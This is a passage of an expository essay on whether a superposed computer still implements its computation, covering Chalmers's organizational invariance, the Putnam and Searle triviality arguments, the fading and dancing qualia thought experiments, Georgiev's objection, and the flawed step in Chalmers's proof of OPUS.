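# Whether a computation stays implemented in a quantum superposition, and what that means for conscious digital minds

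## Quantum superposition and the question it raises about computers

Quantum mechanics is the theory physicists use to describe matter and light. They developed it for atoms, but its equations are not limited to small things. The theory allows a physical system to be in a superposition, which is a state that is a weighted sum of other states. A computer is a physical system, so it could in theory be in a superposition of two different calculations. Philosophers and physicists have disagreed since the 1990s about what such a computer would be computing. If conscious experience arises from computation, as some of them believe, the disagreement extends to what the computer would experience.

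In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if a machine carries out a computation in some physical state, it also carries it out in a superposition containing that state, so a superposed brain or computer would host ordinary, definite experiences. Alex Byrne and Ned Hall replied in *Chalmers on Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics* (1999) that the argument fails. In *Byrne and Hall on Everett and Chalmers* (2001), the physicist Lev Vaidman defended a narrower version of Chalmers's claim, using a very simple computer as his example.

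### A computer that squares 5 or 10

Vaidman's computer works in an entirely classical way. It squares 5 if someone presses one key and 10 if they press another. Throughout either run, each register (a small physical unit that stores part of the data) holds a definite value.

A quantum event can also choose the key. A device presses the first key if a particle is in one state and the second key if it is in another, and the particle starts in an equal superposition of the two. If the whole arrangement follows the basic equation of quantum mechanics without interruption, the computer ends up in a superposition of two runs. One term describes a machine that will reach 25, and the other describes a machine that will reach 100.

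Is the computer computing 25, 100, both or neither? The sum contains a full description of each run, including every register, which supports "both". But any register that differs between the runs has no single definite value, which supports "neither". Answering "only 25" or "only 100" seems arbitrary because the two runs enter the sum on equal terms, although some versions of quantum mechanics add a physical fact that singles out one run.

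The question matters more if the program is a digital mind, meaning a conscious subject whose experience arises from a computation run on a machine, if such a subject is possible. Suppose the first key shows this mind the numeral 5 and the second shows it the numeral 10. There might then be two subjects who each see one numeral, one subject with a confused experience of both, or no subject at all. Chalmers raised these alternatives as an objection to the physicist Hugh Everett, who proposed in 1957 that superpositions extend to observers and treated each term as containing a separate observer. Everett had not explained why the terms should be counted that way, and Chalmers thought that only a theory of consciousness could do so.

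The puzzle does not assume that brains are quantum computers. A quantum computer puts its own working parts into superposition and relies on interference between the terms to reach its answer. Vaidman's machine is put into superposition from outside, and it would run just as well in a world without quantum mechanics. The puzzle also does not depend on a quantum explanation of consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that a correct theory of quantum gravity may contain something no computer can reproduce, and that human thought draws on it. Chalmers rejects that suggestion, and he thinks quantum theories of consciousness leave the same explanatory gap as classical ones. He instead starts with a theory of consciousness and asks what it implies about a brain in superposition.

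### States, amplitudes and overlaps

A single quantum bit is enough to introduce the physics. It has two basic states, written $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, where the bracket simply marks the name of a state. A particle's spin, which can be "up" or "down", is a physical example. The general state of the bit is

$$|\psi\rangle = a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle .$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the amplitudes, which may be negative or complex. The squares of their sizes add up to 1 and give the probabilities of getting 0 or 1 when someone measures the bit. With amplitudes $1/2$ and $\sqrt{3}/2$, for instance, the result is 0 a quarter of the time and 1 three quarters of the time.

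Amplitudes carry more information than probabilities do. Consider these two states:

$$|+\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|0\rangle + |1\rangle), \qquad |-\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|0\rangle - |1\rangle).$$

The states $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ both give 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they are physically different, and another measurement can tell them apart every time. Such a measurement exists for a pair of states exactly when their overlap, or inner product, is zero, in which case the states are called orthogonal. For real amplitudes, the overlap is found by multiplying the matching amplitudes and adding the results. For $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ this gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$.

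The same idea applies to the whole computer. Let $|P\rangle$ be its complete state at some moment while it squares 5, and $|Q\rangle$ its complete state at the same moment while it squares 10. If each register has its own state, the overlap of $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ is the product of the overlaps of the individual registers. One zero overlap makes the product zero, so $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ can be orthogonal because of a single register, even if a million others agree. Exact orthogonality is a slight idealisation for real objects. Vaidman observed in *Discussion* (2000), an earlier version of his note, that quantum waves have tails, so the states behind two different experiences can overlap a little. He judged the overlaps small enough to neglect.

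### One state, many sums

A basis is a set of orthogonal states from which every state of a system can be built as a sum. The states $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ form a basis for the quantum bit. So do $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$, and in that basis it is $|0\rangle$ that looks like a superposition:

$$|0\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|+\rangle + |-\rangle).$$

This second basis is one of infinitely many. For any angle $\theta$, the states $|u\rangle = \cos\theta\,|0\rangle + \sin\theta\,|1\rangle$ and $|v\rangle = -\sin\theta\,|0\rangle + \cos\theta\,|1\rangle$ also form a basis, and $|0\rangle$ equals $\cos\theta\,|u\rangle - \sin\theta\,|v\rangle$. Writing the state in a different basis doesn't change the state, just as turning the axes on a sheet of paper changes an arrow's components without moving the arrow.

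Being a superposition is therefore not a property a state has on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* says it is "simply an error" to talk as if some states were superpositions and others were not. It adds that people who talk this way usually mean that some states give definite values for large-scale quantities and others do not. That distinction is sound, but it depends on the large-scale quantities as well as the state.

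Vaidman's computer has the same freedom. Besides $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ one can define

$$|R_+\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|P\rangle + |Q\rangle), \qquad |R_-\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|P\rangle - |Q\rangle).$$

These two states are orthogonal as well, and adding them gives back the machine that squares 5:

$$|P\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|R_+\rangle + |R_-\rangle).$$

Mathematically, then, a calculator doing a single sum is as much a superposition as the machine doing two. People find $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ more natural because they belong to the register basis, in which every register holds a definite value. Whether the register basis is more than a convenient choice is a large part of the dispute, because Vaidman derives a contradiction from Chalmers's principle by applying it to $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$. Chalmers denied that the mathematics supplies a preferred basis,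 meaning one with a claim to describe what is really there.

Chalmers uses an operation called projection to find the original computation inside a superposed machine. The projection of one state onto another is the part of the first that lies along the second. For example, the projection of $|R_+\rangle$ onto $|P\rangle$ is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|P\rangle$, which keeps the squaring of 5 and discards the rest. One can also project onto a set of states, such as all those in which the third register holds a 1.

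### How a superposed machine changes over time

Between measurements, quantum states change according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation is deterministic, so the state now fixes the state later. It is also linear. If $|A\rangle$ would turn into $|A'\rangle$ and $|B\rangle$ into $|B'\rangle$, then

$$a|A\rangle + b|B\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; a|A'\rangle + b|B'\rangle .$$

Because quantum evolution is linear, each term evolves as it would alone, and its amplitude does not change. The computer therefore goes through all the usual steps of squaring 5 in one term and of squaring 10 in the other. The final state is an equal sum of a machine displaying 25 and a machine displaying 100, not a machine displaying the average, 62.5, or a blend of the two numbers. This linearity is the main physical support for the idea that both computations take place.

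The evolution is also unitary, which means that it preserves the overlap between any two states. Suppose the keys stood for 5 and −5, so that both runs ended with 25 on the display. The two complete states would still be orthogonal at the end, because they had zero overlap at the start. If the machine had wiped its input register, the difference between the runs would have to remain somewhere else, perhaps in the heat the machine gave off.

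Systems that interact usually lose their separate states. Before the key goes down, the particle has one state and the computer has another. Afterwards the pair is in the state

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|\text{up}\rangle|P\rangle + |\text{down}\rangle|Q\rangle\big),$$

and no choice of one state for the particle and one for the computer reproduces it. Physicists call this entanglement. Strictly speaking, then, the computer by itself is not in the state $|R_+\rangle$ after a quantum event has chosen its key. The simple description returns if one counts the particle and the key-pressing device as parts of the machine.

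Entanglement with the surroundings leads to decoherence. Take a quantum bit in the state $|+\rangle$ and test whether it is in $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$. The result is $|+\rangle$ every time, because the contributions of $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ to the other result cancel. This is interference, and it is how an experimenter can tell that both terms were present. Now let a stray particle bounce off the bit first and finish in state $|E_0\rangle$ if the bit is 0 and $|E_1\rangle$ if it is 1. The probability of the result $|+\rangle$ becomes

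$$\tfrac12\,(1 + r),$$

where $r$ is the overlap of $|E_0\rangle$ and $|E_1\rangle$ (its real part, if the overlap is complex). If the stray particle carries away no trace of the bit, $r$ is 1 and the interference is intact. If it carries a perfect record, $r$ is 0 and the test comes out half and half, exactly as it would for a bit that had been 0 or 1 all along on the toss of a coin.

The superposition still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003) explains that the relation between the terms that produces interference now belongs to the bit and the stray particle together, and only an experiment on both could reveal it. For a machine surrounded by air and light, no one could perform that experiment in practice. The terms then evolve almost independently, and physicists call them branches.

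Decoherence also affects some bases differently from others. The surroundings suppress interference between the states that the interaction disturbs least. These are often states with fairly definite positions, because most interactions depend on position. Register values that correspond to different arrangements of matter are normally states of this kind. This gives the register basis some physical significance in an ordinary computer, but only because of how the computer interacts with its surroundings.

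### The measurement problem and four answers to it

When someone reads the display, linearity applies to the reader too, so the result should be an equal sum of a person who sees 25 and a person who sees 100. Yet anyone who looks at a display sees one number. Textbooks therefore add a second rule, the measurement postulate, under which a measured state collapses at random into one with a definite value, with probabilities given by the squared amplitudes. Together the two rules predict experiments extremely well, but they don't specify when one takes over from the other, and one would not expect a basic law of nature to refer to "measurement". This is the measurement problem. Decoherence alone does not solve it, because it explains why the terms stop interfering but leaves all of them in place.

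Everett dropped the second rule. On the Everett interpretation, also called many-worlds, the state never collapses, and the reader sees 25 in one branch and 100 in another. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, describe it as the most popular realist interpretation among surveyed physicists. They say its two main problems are the choice of a basis for dividing the state into branches and the meaning of probability.

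Other physicists keep collapse but treat it as an ordinary physical process. In the best-known theory of spontaneous collapse, which Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber published in 1986, every particle has a tiny chance each second of collapsing to a narrow region. A computer contains so many particles that one of the superposed runs would very soon hold nearly all the amplitude.

Eugene Wigner proposed in 1961 that consciousness causes collapse. On this view, the superposition of runs would last until it affected a conscious being. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) developed more precise versions of this idea without endorsing it.

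Hidden-variable theories add something to the quantum state. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles always have definite positions, and the uncollapsed state guides their motion. The particles that make up the computer therefore take part in only one of the two runs.

The puzzle about the computer is most pressing for Everettians, who hold that both runs continue to exist, but the other three camps also face it. Collapse theories allow the superposition to exist at least briefly. On Bohm's theory, the run without particles keeps all its structure in the guiding state, which leaves open whether anything computes there.

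### Two principles with the same name

In physics, the superposition principle is the rule that if a system can be in $|\psi\rangle$ and can be in $|\phi\rangle$, it can also be in a weighted sum of the two. Chalmers gave the same name to a different claim: if a theory of consciousness predicts that a system in a complete physical state P gives rise to a certain experience, it also predicts that experience for a system in a superposition of P with states orthogonal to P.

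He derives this principle from the claim that computations survive superposition, which Byrne and Hall named OPUS ("organizational preservation under superposition"). Neither the principle nor OPUS follows from the physicists' rule alone. Someone can accept that a computer could be in the state $|R_+\rangle$ and correctly calculate how that state will evolve, but still deny that the machine is squaring 5.

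## What it takes to implement a computation, and why experience might depend on it

We need to know what it takes for an ordinary machine to square 5 before we can decide whether a superposed machine is doing so. Implementation is the relation between an abstract program and a physical computer that runs it. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) says that a physical system implements a computation when the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. He wrote that paper in 1993, published part of it in 1994 in *On Implementing a Computation*, and gave essentially the same definition in chapter 9 of *The Conscious Mind*.

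### A machine with two parts

Chalmers spells out the definition for combinatorial-state automata, a class of computations broad enough to cover the other kinds. The total state of such an automaton is a list, $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$, whose items might stand for the registers of a computer. Each item can take finitely many values, and has a rule that gives its next value from the current values of all the items and the current input.

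A physical system implements the automaton when it meets two conditions. First, it must be possible to divide its physical state into part-states $[s^1, s^2, \dots, s^n]$, each belonging to a separate region of the system, and to define a mapping $f$ from these part-states to the formal values. Inputs and outputs need mappings too. Second, for every rule of the automaton, being in a state that $f$ maps to the rule's starting state and receiving the matching input must reliably cause the system to enter a state that $f$ maps to the rule's result and to produce the matching output.

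A very small automaton shows what this involves. It has two parts, $A$ and $B$, which can each be 0 or 1, and one input, a key that is up ($K = 0$) or down ($K = 1$). It has no output. At each step the parts change by the rules

$$A' = B, \qquad B' = A \oplus B \oplus K,$$

where $\oplus$ is addition with $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Written out in full, the rules are:

| Old state $[A, B]$ | New state, key up | New state, key down |
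|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] |
| [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| [1, 1] | [1, 0] | [1, 1] |

Suppose a device has a left circuit and a right circuit. Let $f$ map a low left voltage (below 1 volt) to $A = 0$ and a high one (above 4 volts) to $A = 1$, and let it map the right voltage to $B$ in the same way. If the left circuit starts low and the right one high, and no one touches the key, the automaton goes from [0, 1] to [1, 1], then to [1, 0], then back to [0, 1]. The device should therefore go from low–high to high–high, then to high–low, then back to low–high.

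A device that does this has displayed only three of the eight entries in the table, but to implement the automaton it must satisfy the other five as well. It must be true, for example, that if someone had set both circuits low, they would have stayed low, and that if someone had pressed the key while the device was in high–low, both would have gone low. These claims can be true of a device whose key nobody ever presses, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

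### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The extra entries matter because of an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1988. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, an automaton whose states are single labels rather than lists. John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, saying that his wall could be seen as running the word processor WordStar. If they are right, and running a suitable program is enough to have a mind, then a rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that computation could not be the basis of a theory of mind.

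Putnam's method relies on the rock never being in exactly the same complete state twice, because changing radiation and gravity reach it all the time. He divides the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 into one-minute stretches and calls the states the rock passes through in them $s_1$ to $s_7$. To find an automaton that alternates between two states, he defines $a$ as the physical state "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$". The rock then passes through $a, b, a, b, a, b, a$. The same method gives the run of the two-circuit device if we label the first, fourth and seventh minutes [0, 1], the second and fifth [1, 1], and the third and sixth [1, 0].

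Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's labels reproduce only one run of an automaton, not the automaton. The transitions aren't reliable, because a slight change in the rock's surroundings at 12:03 could have put the rock in a state with no label. The labels also omit every transition that didn't occur during those seven minutes. In the two-part example, nothing in the rock corresponds to [0, 0] or to the key.

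Chalmers didn't object to the artificial "or" states, because he doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule out such implementations. He also showed that a rock implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states, whatever happens around it, and never runs out of new ones. The dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, successive clock readings can stand for the run that starts at [0, 1], and with the dial at 2, for the run that starts at [0, 0]. Every transition is then reliable, and every formal state has a physical counterpart.

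Adding inputs makes the trick harder, but it still works if the system produces the right outputs and has a memory that records every input it has received. Chalmers's example is a machine that prints zero whatever number it receives. If the machine also has a dial and an input memory, it implements a program that tests whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way. Chalmers called this result counterintuitive and concluded that automata with unstructured states are the wrong model for a mind.

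A computation whose states have parts is much harder to fake, because every combination of part-states has to lead to the right result. Even when the left circuit is low, for example, its next state depends on whether the right circuit is low or high. A fake would have to store the history of every part inside every other part. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admitted that his definition doesn't exclude such fakes in principle, though none could run for long before outgrowing the universe. He left the search for a condition that would exclude them to later work.

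A system is also unlikely to satisfy the conditions by luck. The table has eight entries with four possible results each. If an object has a fixed division into two parts with two values each, and its transitions are arbitrary, the chance that they match every entry is 1 in $4^8$, or 1 in 65,536. For an automaton with 1,000 parts and ten values for each part, Chalmers put the chance below 1 in $(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}$.

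These replies rely on transitions that never happen, which some critics think should not count. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a related difficulty in 1989. Blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of a brain or machine changes what the system would have done but not what it does, and Maudlin found it implausible that this could change or remove the system's experience. Chalmers answered that facts about what a system would have done are part of its computational organization, and said that Maudlin's argument needed separate treatment. Under Chalmers's definition, rocks do not run WordStar, but if Maudlin is right, experience does not depend on computation in Chalmers's sense.

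### The freedom that remains

The definition fixes how a system must behave once someone has chosen its part-states, but it leaves much freedom in choosing them. A wheel with four positions shows why Chalmers requires the parts to be separate regions. Suppose $A$ is 0 at positions 1 and 2 and 1 at positions 3 and 4, while $B$ is 0 at positions 1 and 3 and 1 at positions 2 and 4. A wheel that moves from 2 to 4 to 3 and back to 2, and stays at 1 if placed there, then satisfies every entry in the "key up" column. But it has no two parts that interact, because $A$ and $B$ both describe the position of the whole wheel. Without the requirement of separate regions, anything that implements an automaton with unstructured states would also implement the matching automaton with parts.

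Chalmers stipulated this requirement but thought it might be too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, the value of a variable can move from one physical location to another, so a single item on the formal list has no fixed region. He suggested that a looser kind of independence might be enough but didn't specify it exactly. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that even with this requirement, finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations, much like those Chalmers introduced such automata to avoid. Miłkowski (2011) largely accepts Chalmers's structural analysis but objects to his specifying every computation as a combinatorial-state automaton.

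One object can also implement several automata at once. A desktop computer may run a text editor and a clock program together, and it also runs every simpler automaton that those programs contain. Whether the computer implements a given automaton is an objective matter, but no single automaton is *the* computation it performs. If two of them were each sufficient for a mind, Chalmers would expect two minds. He suggested ascribing a mind to the pair of system and automaton rather than to the system alone. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation all allow such cases, and he thinks this counts against the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind.

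Engineers settle the choice of part-states when they design a circuit. In the quantum case the choice is a problem, because the same state can be written in any number of bases. The definition also assumes that every part is in one of its part-states. A machine in the state $|R_+\rangle$ doesn't meet that assumption in the register basis, so Chalmers has to extend the definition to apply it there.

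### The principle of organizational invariance

Implementing a computation does not by itself imply having experiences. Chalmers connects the two with a principle about functional organization, the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. An organization is specified by the number of parts, the number of possible states for each part, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. It is fine-grained if it is detailed enough to determine what the system can do. For a brain, that might mean one part per neuron, though a coarser level might also be enough.

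Chalmers proposes a principle of organizational invariance: if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with "the same fine-grained functional organization will have qualitatively identical experiences" (*The Conscious Mind*, Oxford, 1996, p. 249). Two systems share an organization only if they are in corresponding states at the same time, so a person who is awake doesn't share one with a sleeping twin. Chalmers offers the principle as a law of nature. He thinks a system with a person's organization and no experience is conceivable but ruled out by the laws of nature in the actual world. He supports the principle with two thought experiments, which he presents as plausibility arguments, not proofs.

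### Fading qualia

The first thought experiment is meant to show that a silicon copy of a conscious brain could not lack experience. Suppose a robot could have exactly a person's functional organization but no qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. Surgeons could then turn the person into the robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Because each chip does the job of the neuron it replaced, the functional organization stays the same throughout.

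One could object that no chip can do everything a neuron does. Chalmers replies that the principle covers only systems that share a brain's organization, so if no silicon system can share it, the principle doesn't apply to silicon. Someone might instead accept the two ends of the series but doubt the mixed brains in between, because the connecting equipment would have to fit into a tiny space. Chalmers sees no deep principle that rules them out, and the mixed brain only needs to work for a few seconds.

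The series starts with rich experience and ends, by assumption, with none. If experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules in it, would remove a whole field of experience. The laws of physics contain no such jumps. Even systems that are extremely sensitive to small changes, such as the weather, depend on them continuously, with intermediate cases. Chalmers cannot rule out a sudden jump, but he thinks it very improbable.

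So experience would have to fade. Chalmers imagines a subject halfway along, called Joe, who is watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, and his judgments have the same causes and effects as the original person's, but he experiences a tepid pink. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the alternative, that Joe's experience never faded and the robot is conscious too.

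Searle described a similar case differently. His patient realises that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. The patient's beliefs would be true but would have no effect on what he says. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the system for these new beliefs to be. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, and the chips are doing the jobs of the neurons they replaced. Unless beliefs are independent of everything physical, a new thought such as "I can't see anything" would require some difference in processing, but the processing is the same as before.

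A more direct objection is that people are sometimes badly mistaken about their own experience. Some blind patients, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, while Joe's work as well as anyone's. This reply depends on the generalisation that rational subjects are usually right about what they experience. All the evidence for that generalisation comes from people whose brains, unlike Joe's, consist entirely of neurons. Chalmers acknowledges that an opponent can accept that Joe is mistaken, a position he considers unattractive but not obviously wrong.

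### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't show that the robot's experiences would be the *same* as the person's. Suppose the person sees red where the robot sees blue. The subjects in between might see intermediate colours without being badly mistaken. Chalmers therefore gives another argument, which he considers stronger and which also applies to a robot with no experience.

He divides the replacement into ten steps, each affecting a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from one to the other, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. The silicon circuit from that step can be installed in the person's head next to the neural circuit it copies, with a switch between them. The person sees red until someone flips the switch. Their working brain is then the same as that of the next subject in the series, who sees something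 more like blue. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the colour dance between the two.

But the organization is the same in both positions of the switch. The person keeps talking about the apple on the desk without pausing or looking surprised, because any such reaction would require a difference in processing. Chalmers concludes that we should reject the hypothesis because it implies that a person cannot notice a striking change in an experience they are attending to. He adds that molecules in everyone's brain constantly change while their functional role stays the same, so if qualia depended on such details, our own might be changing now without our noticing.

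The switch replaces only a tenth of the brain at a time because, if it replaced half, an opponent could say that flipping it creates a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with. But each small step might shift a colour only to a very similar shade, and the change might go unnoticed. Chalmers replies that colour experience probably depends on a small area of the brain, which one step could replace completely. The argument also does not cover copies that run much faster or slower than a brain, as computer simulations often would, because their circuits cannot be swapped into it. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to matter when nothing else does.

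Experiments on attention are the best evidence that large changes can go unnoticed. Chalmers cites 1995 work by Rensink and colleagues, in which viewers missed substantial changes to a picture when they weren't attending to the part that changed. He replies that these findings apply only to unattended experience. An opponent who relied on them would have to hold that qualia depend on organization when we attend to them and on something else when we don't.

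Chalmers says we know in advance that the subject would report a constant red if someone carried out the experiment. He thinks such a report would be hard to dispute, but it would be weak evidence, because the set-up guarantees that the subject would say the same thing whether or not the colour danced. The case for invariance rests on how implausible an unnoticeable change would be, and no report could add much to that.

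### From a brain to a program

Together, the account of implementation and the principle of organizational invariance imply what Searle called strong artificial intelligence, the view that running a suitable program is enough for having a mind. A combinatorial-state automaton can formally describe the fine-grained organization of a conscious brain. Its state is a list with one item for each neuron, and its rules specify how each neuron's state depends on the others. Any system that implements this automaton therefore has the same organization as the brain and, according to the principle of organizational invariance, the same experiences.

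In an ordinary computer simulating a brain, voltages in memory would correspond to the states of the neurons and would affect one another in the same pattern. Chalmers agrees with the common objection that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, because being a hurricane depends on air and wind as well as on causal pattern. But if invariance is true, experience depends only on causal pattern, which the brain simulation reproduces.

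Searle's counterexample is a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a program by hand, without understanding any Chinese. Chalmers responds with another gradual replacement. Tiny demons replace the neurons in a Chinese speaker's head, one for each neuron. Demons then take over one another's work until a single demon is left, updating billions of slips of paper. The slips still affect one another as the neurons did, but now through the demon. Chalmers concludes that the system of slips, not the demon, would have the experience of understanding Chinese, so the demon's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the experience is missing.

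The conclusion assumes that a finite number of parts with a finite number of relevant states can capture what matters in a brain. Chalmers defends this by pointing to biological noise. If random fluctuations swamp any detail finer than one part in $10^{10}$, the brain cannot rely on such detail, and a simulation accurate to one part in $10^{20}$ will do as well as the brain reliably can. The simulation may not do exactly what the brain does on a given occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done. The argument covers only programs that reproduce the organization of a conscious system. Chalmers thinks many other programs might also produce experience, but he leaves open which ones.

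### Georgiev's objection

Danko Georgiev, a physician and researcher, rejects the principle in *Chalmers' principle of organizational invariance makes consciousness fundamental but meaningless spectator*. He argues that it leaves experience with no effect on behaviour, and that quantum mechanics gives neurons and chips different experiences. In the 2019 journal version, he attributes the fault to outdated classical physics.

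According to the argument for causal idleness, if two systems have the same organization, that organization already determines what they do, so adding experience to them cannot change anything. Georgiev finds this absurd, since pain plainly affects what people do. He adds an argument from evolution that goes back to William James. Natural selection can only favour what affects behaviour, so if feelings had no effects, it would be a mystery why injuries hurt and eating is pleasant instead of the other way round.

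Georgiev's argument assumes that experience is something added to the organization. Chalmers does treat it that way, but the invariance principle doesn't require it. Someone who thinks that being in pain *is* being in a certain functional state can accept invariance and say that pain causes whatever that state causes. Giving up invariance wouldn't solve the problem either. If experience depended on the chemistry of neurons, and physical causes still determined all behaviour, any experience over and above the chemistry would also have no effect on behaviour. The objection is serious for Chalmers's dualism, but it has no bearing on superposition.

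Georgiev's quantum argument does bear on invariance, the claim that experience depends only on a system's organization. He suggests that a system's wave function, which is its complete quantum state, may be its conscious experience. Neurons and chips consist of different atoms, so they have different wave functions and, on his view, different experiences, even if they produce the same outputs. As an argument against invariance, this is circular, because the claim that experience depends on the whole wave function already denies that it depends only on organization. Georgiev also says that experiments have yet to verify that minds are quantum coherent systems, as his proposal requires.

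He combines the proposal with a form of panpsychism on which experience is a basic ingredient of all matter. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* argues on independent grounds that panpsychism is incompatible with organizational invariance. A panpsychist may therefore have a reason to reject organizational invariance without relying on any claim about wave functions.

Chalmers's definition of implementation is classical only in assuming that each part of the system has a definite part-state. It doesn't mention classical physics, and a chip that works by quantum mechanics can satisfy it. His thought experiments share the assumption, since they change what the parts are made of but never put them into superposition. On Georgiev's view, the machine in the state $|R_+\rangle$ has a different wave function from the machine in the state $|P\rangle$, so there would be no reason to expect it to have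 the same experience. Chalmers needs the opposite result, so he has to show that the organization present in $|P\rangle$ is still present in $|R_+\rangle$.

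## Chalmers's argument that superposition preserves computation

Chalmers needs this result in chapter 10 of *The Conscious Mind*, where he defends the Everett interpretation. The interpretation appeals to him because it is simple and adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation. But it implies that pointers, cats and brains are nearly always in superpositions, so an Everettian has to explain why the world doesn't look that way.

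### What Everett left unexplained

When someone reads a pointer in a superposition of pointing up and pointing down, Everett counts one observer who perceives "up" and another who perceives "down". Chalmers objects that the person's brain state is also a sum of two other states, each with confused perceptions, so the mathematics alone gives no reason to count observers Everett's way. He quotes a similar complaint from Penrose, who saw no reason why a conscious being should be aware of only one of the alternatives.

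On Chalmers's reading of Everett, there is one physical world, with more in it than people had thought, and any splitting takes place in the minds of observers. Chalmers tries to explain definite experience directly, by asking what experiences a superposed brain would produce, whereas collapse theories and Bohm's theory explain it by first making pointers and brains definite.

Chalmers argues that Everettians need a law of consciousness with independent support. If they had to invent one for the purpose, their interpretation would lose its simplicity and become as ad hoc as he thinks Bohm's is. Organizational invariance has independent support because Chalmers had already argued for it with neurons and silicon chips, without mentioning quantum mechanics.

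### From computation to experience

Chalmers defines a maximal physical state, P, as one that fully characterises a system's intrinsic physical state at a time, and a maximal phenomenal state, E, as one that characterises a subject's entire experience at a time. His superposition principle (p. 349) is that if his theory predicts E for a system in P, it also predicts E for a system in a superposition of P with orthogonal physical states.

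OPUS (p. 350) is the matching claim that a system in such a superposition implements every computation that a system in P implements. Organizational invariance links this claim to the one about experience. Suppose a brain in state P has experience E and implements a computation C that captures its fine-grained organization. OPUS implies that the superposed brain also implements C, and organizational invariance then implies that it gives rise to a subject whose experience is indistinguishable from E.

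The same reasoning applies to every orthogonal term that would produce an experience on its own. The brain that perceives "up" in one term and "down" in the other therefore produces both experiences. Chalmers concludes that these experiences belong to different subjects, because each is somebody's entire experience and no one can have two entire experiences at once. However, if two terms differ only in the position of a stray atom and both produce E, the principle doesn't determine whether there is one subject or two.

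Chalmers briefly considers another argument for the superposition principle, based on his earlier speculation that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. One might argue that the information in P is still present in the superposition. He doesn't pursue this because the theory isn't specific enough to settle the matter, so the case for the principle rests on OPUS.

### The proof

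Chalmers's one-paragraph proof of OPUS starts with a system in state P that implements C, so there is a mapping from its physical substates to the formal substates of C. For each physical substate S, he defines a new substate S' of the superposed system. The superposed system is in S' if projecting it "onto the hyperplane of P" gives a system in S. Whenever the original system is in S, the superposed one is in S', because P is one of the terms in the superposition. Chalmers then says that, because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the transitions among the new substates mirror those among the old ones. The old transitions mirror the rules of C, so the new ones do too.

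That last step doesn't follow. The proof relies on the assumption that projecting a state and then letting it evolve gives the same result as letting it evolve and then projecting it. This is not true in general, even though quantum evolution is linear. In his online responses to critics, Chalmers accepted that the step was a mistake and credited the physicist Jacques Mallah with pointing it out first.

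Whether the argument holds depends on what one projects onto, and the phrase "hyperplane of P" doesn't specify this. In geometry, a hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the space around it, whereas a single quantum state picks out only a line. The phrase could mean the state P itself as it changes over time, or fixed sets of states that share the same register values.

### Projecting onto the moving state

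Take the state $|P(t)\rangle$ of the machine that squares 5, and let $|\Psi(t)\rangle$ be the state of the superposed machine. Write $\langle A|B\rangle$ for the overlap of two states, $U$ for the evolution from time 0 to time $t$, and $U^\dagger$ for the operation that undoes it. Then

$$\langle P(t)|\Psi(t)\rangle = \langle P(0)|U^\dagger U|\Psi(0)\rangle = \langle P(0)|\Psi(0)\rangle .$$

The overlap never changes, so if it starts at $1/\sqrt2$, as it does for $|R_+\rangle$, the projection onto $|P(t)\rangle$ is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|P(t)\rangle$ at every moment and passes through all the stages of squaring 5. Vaidman suggests a version of this reading. He projects the initial superposed state onto the state with input 5 and follows the registers from there, which gives the same $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|P(t)\rangle$. He claims only that this approximately follows Chalmers's proof.

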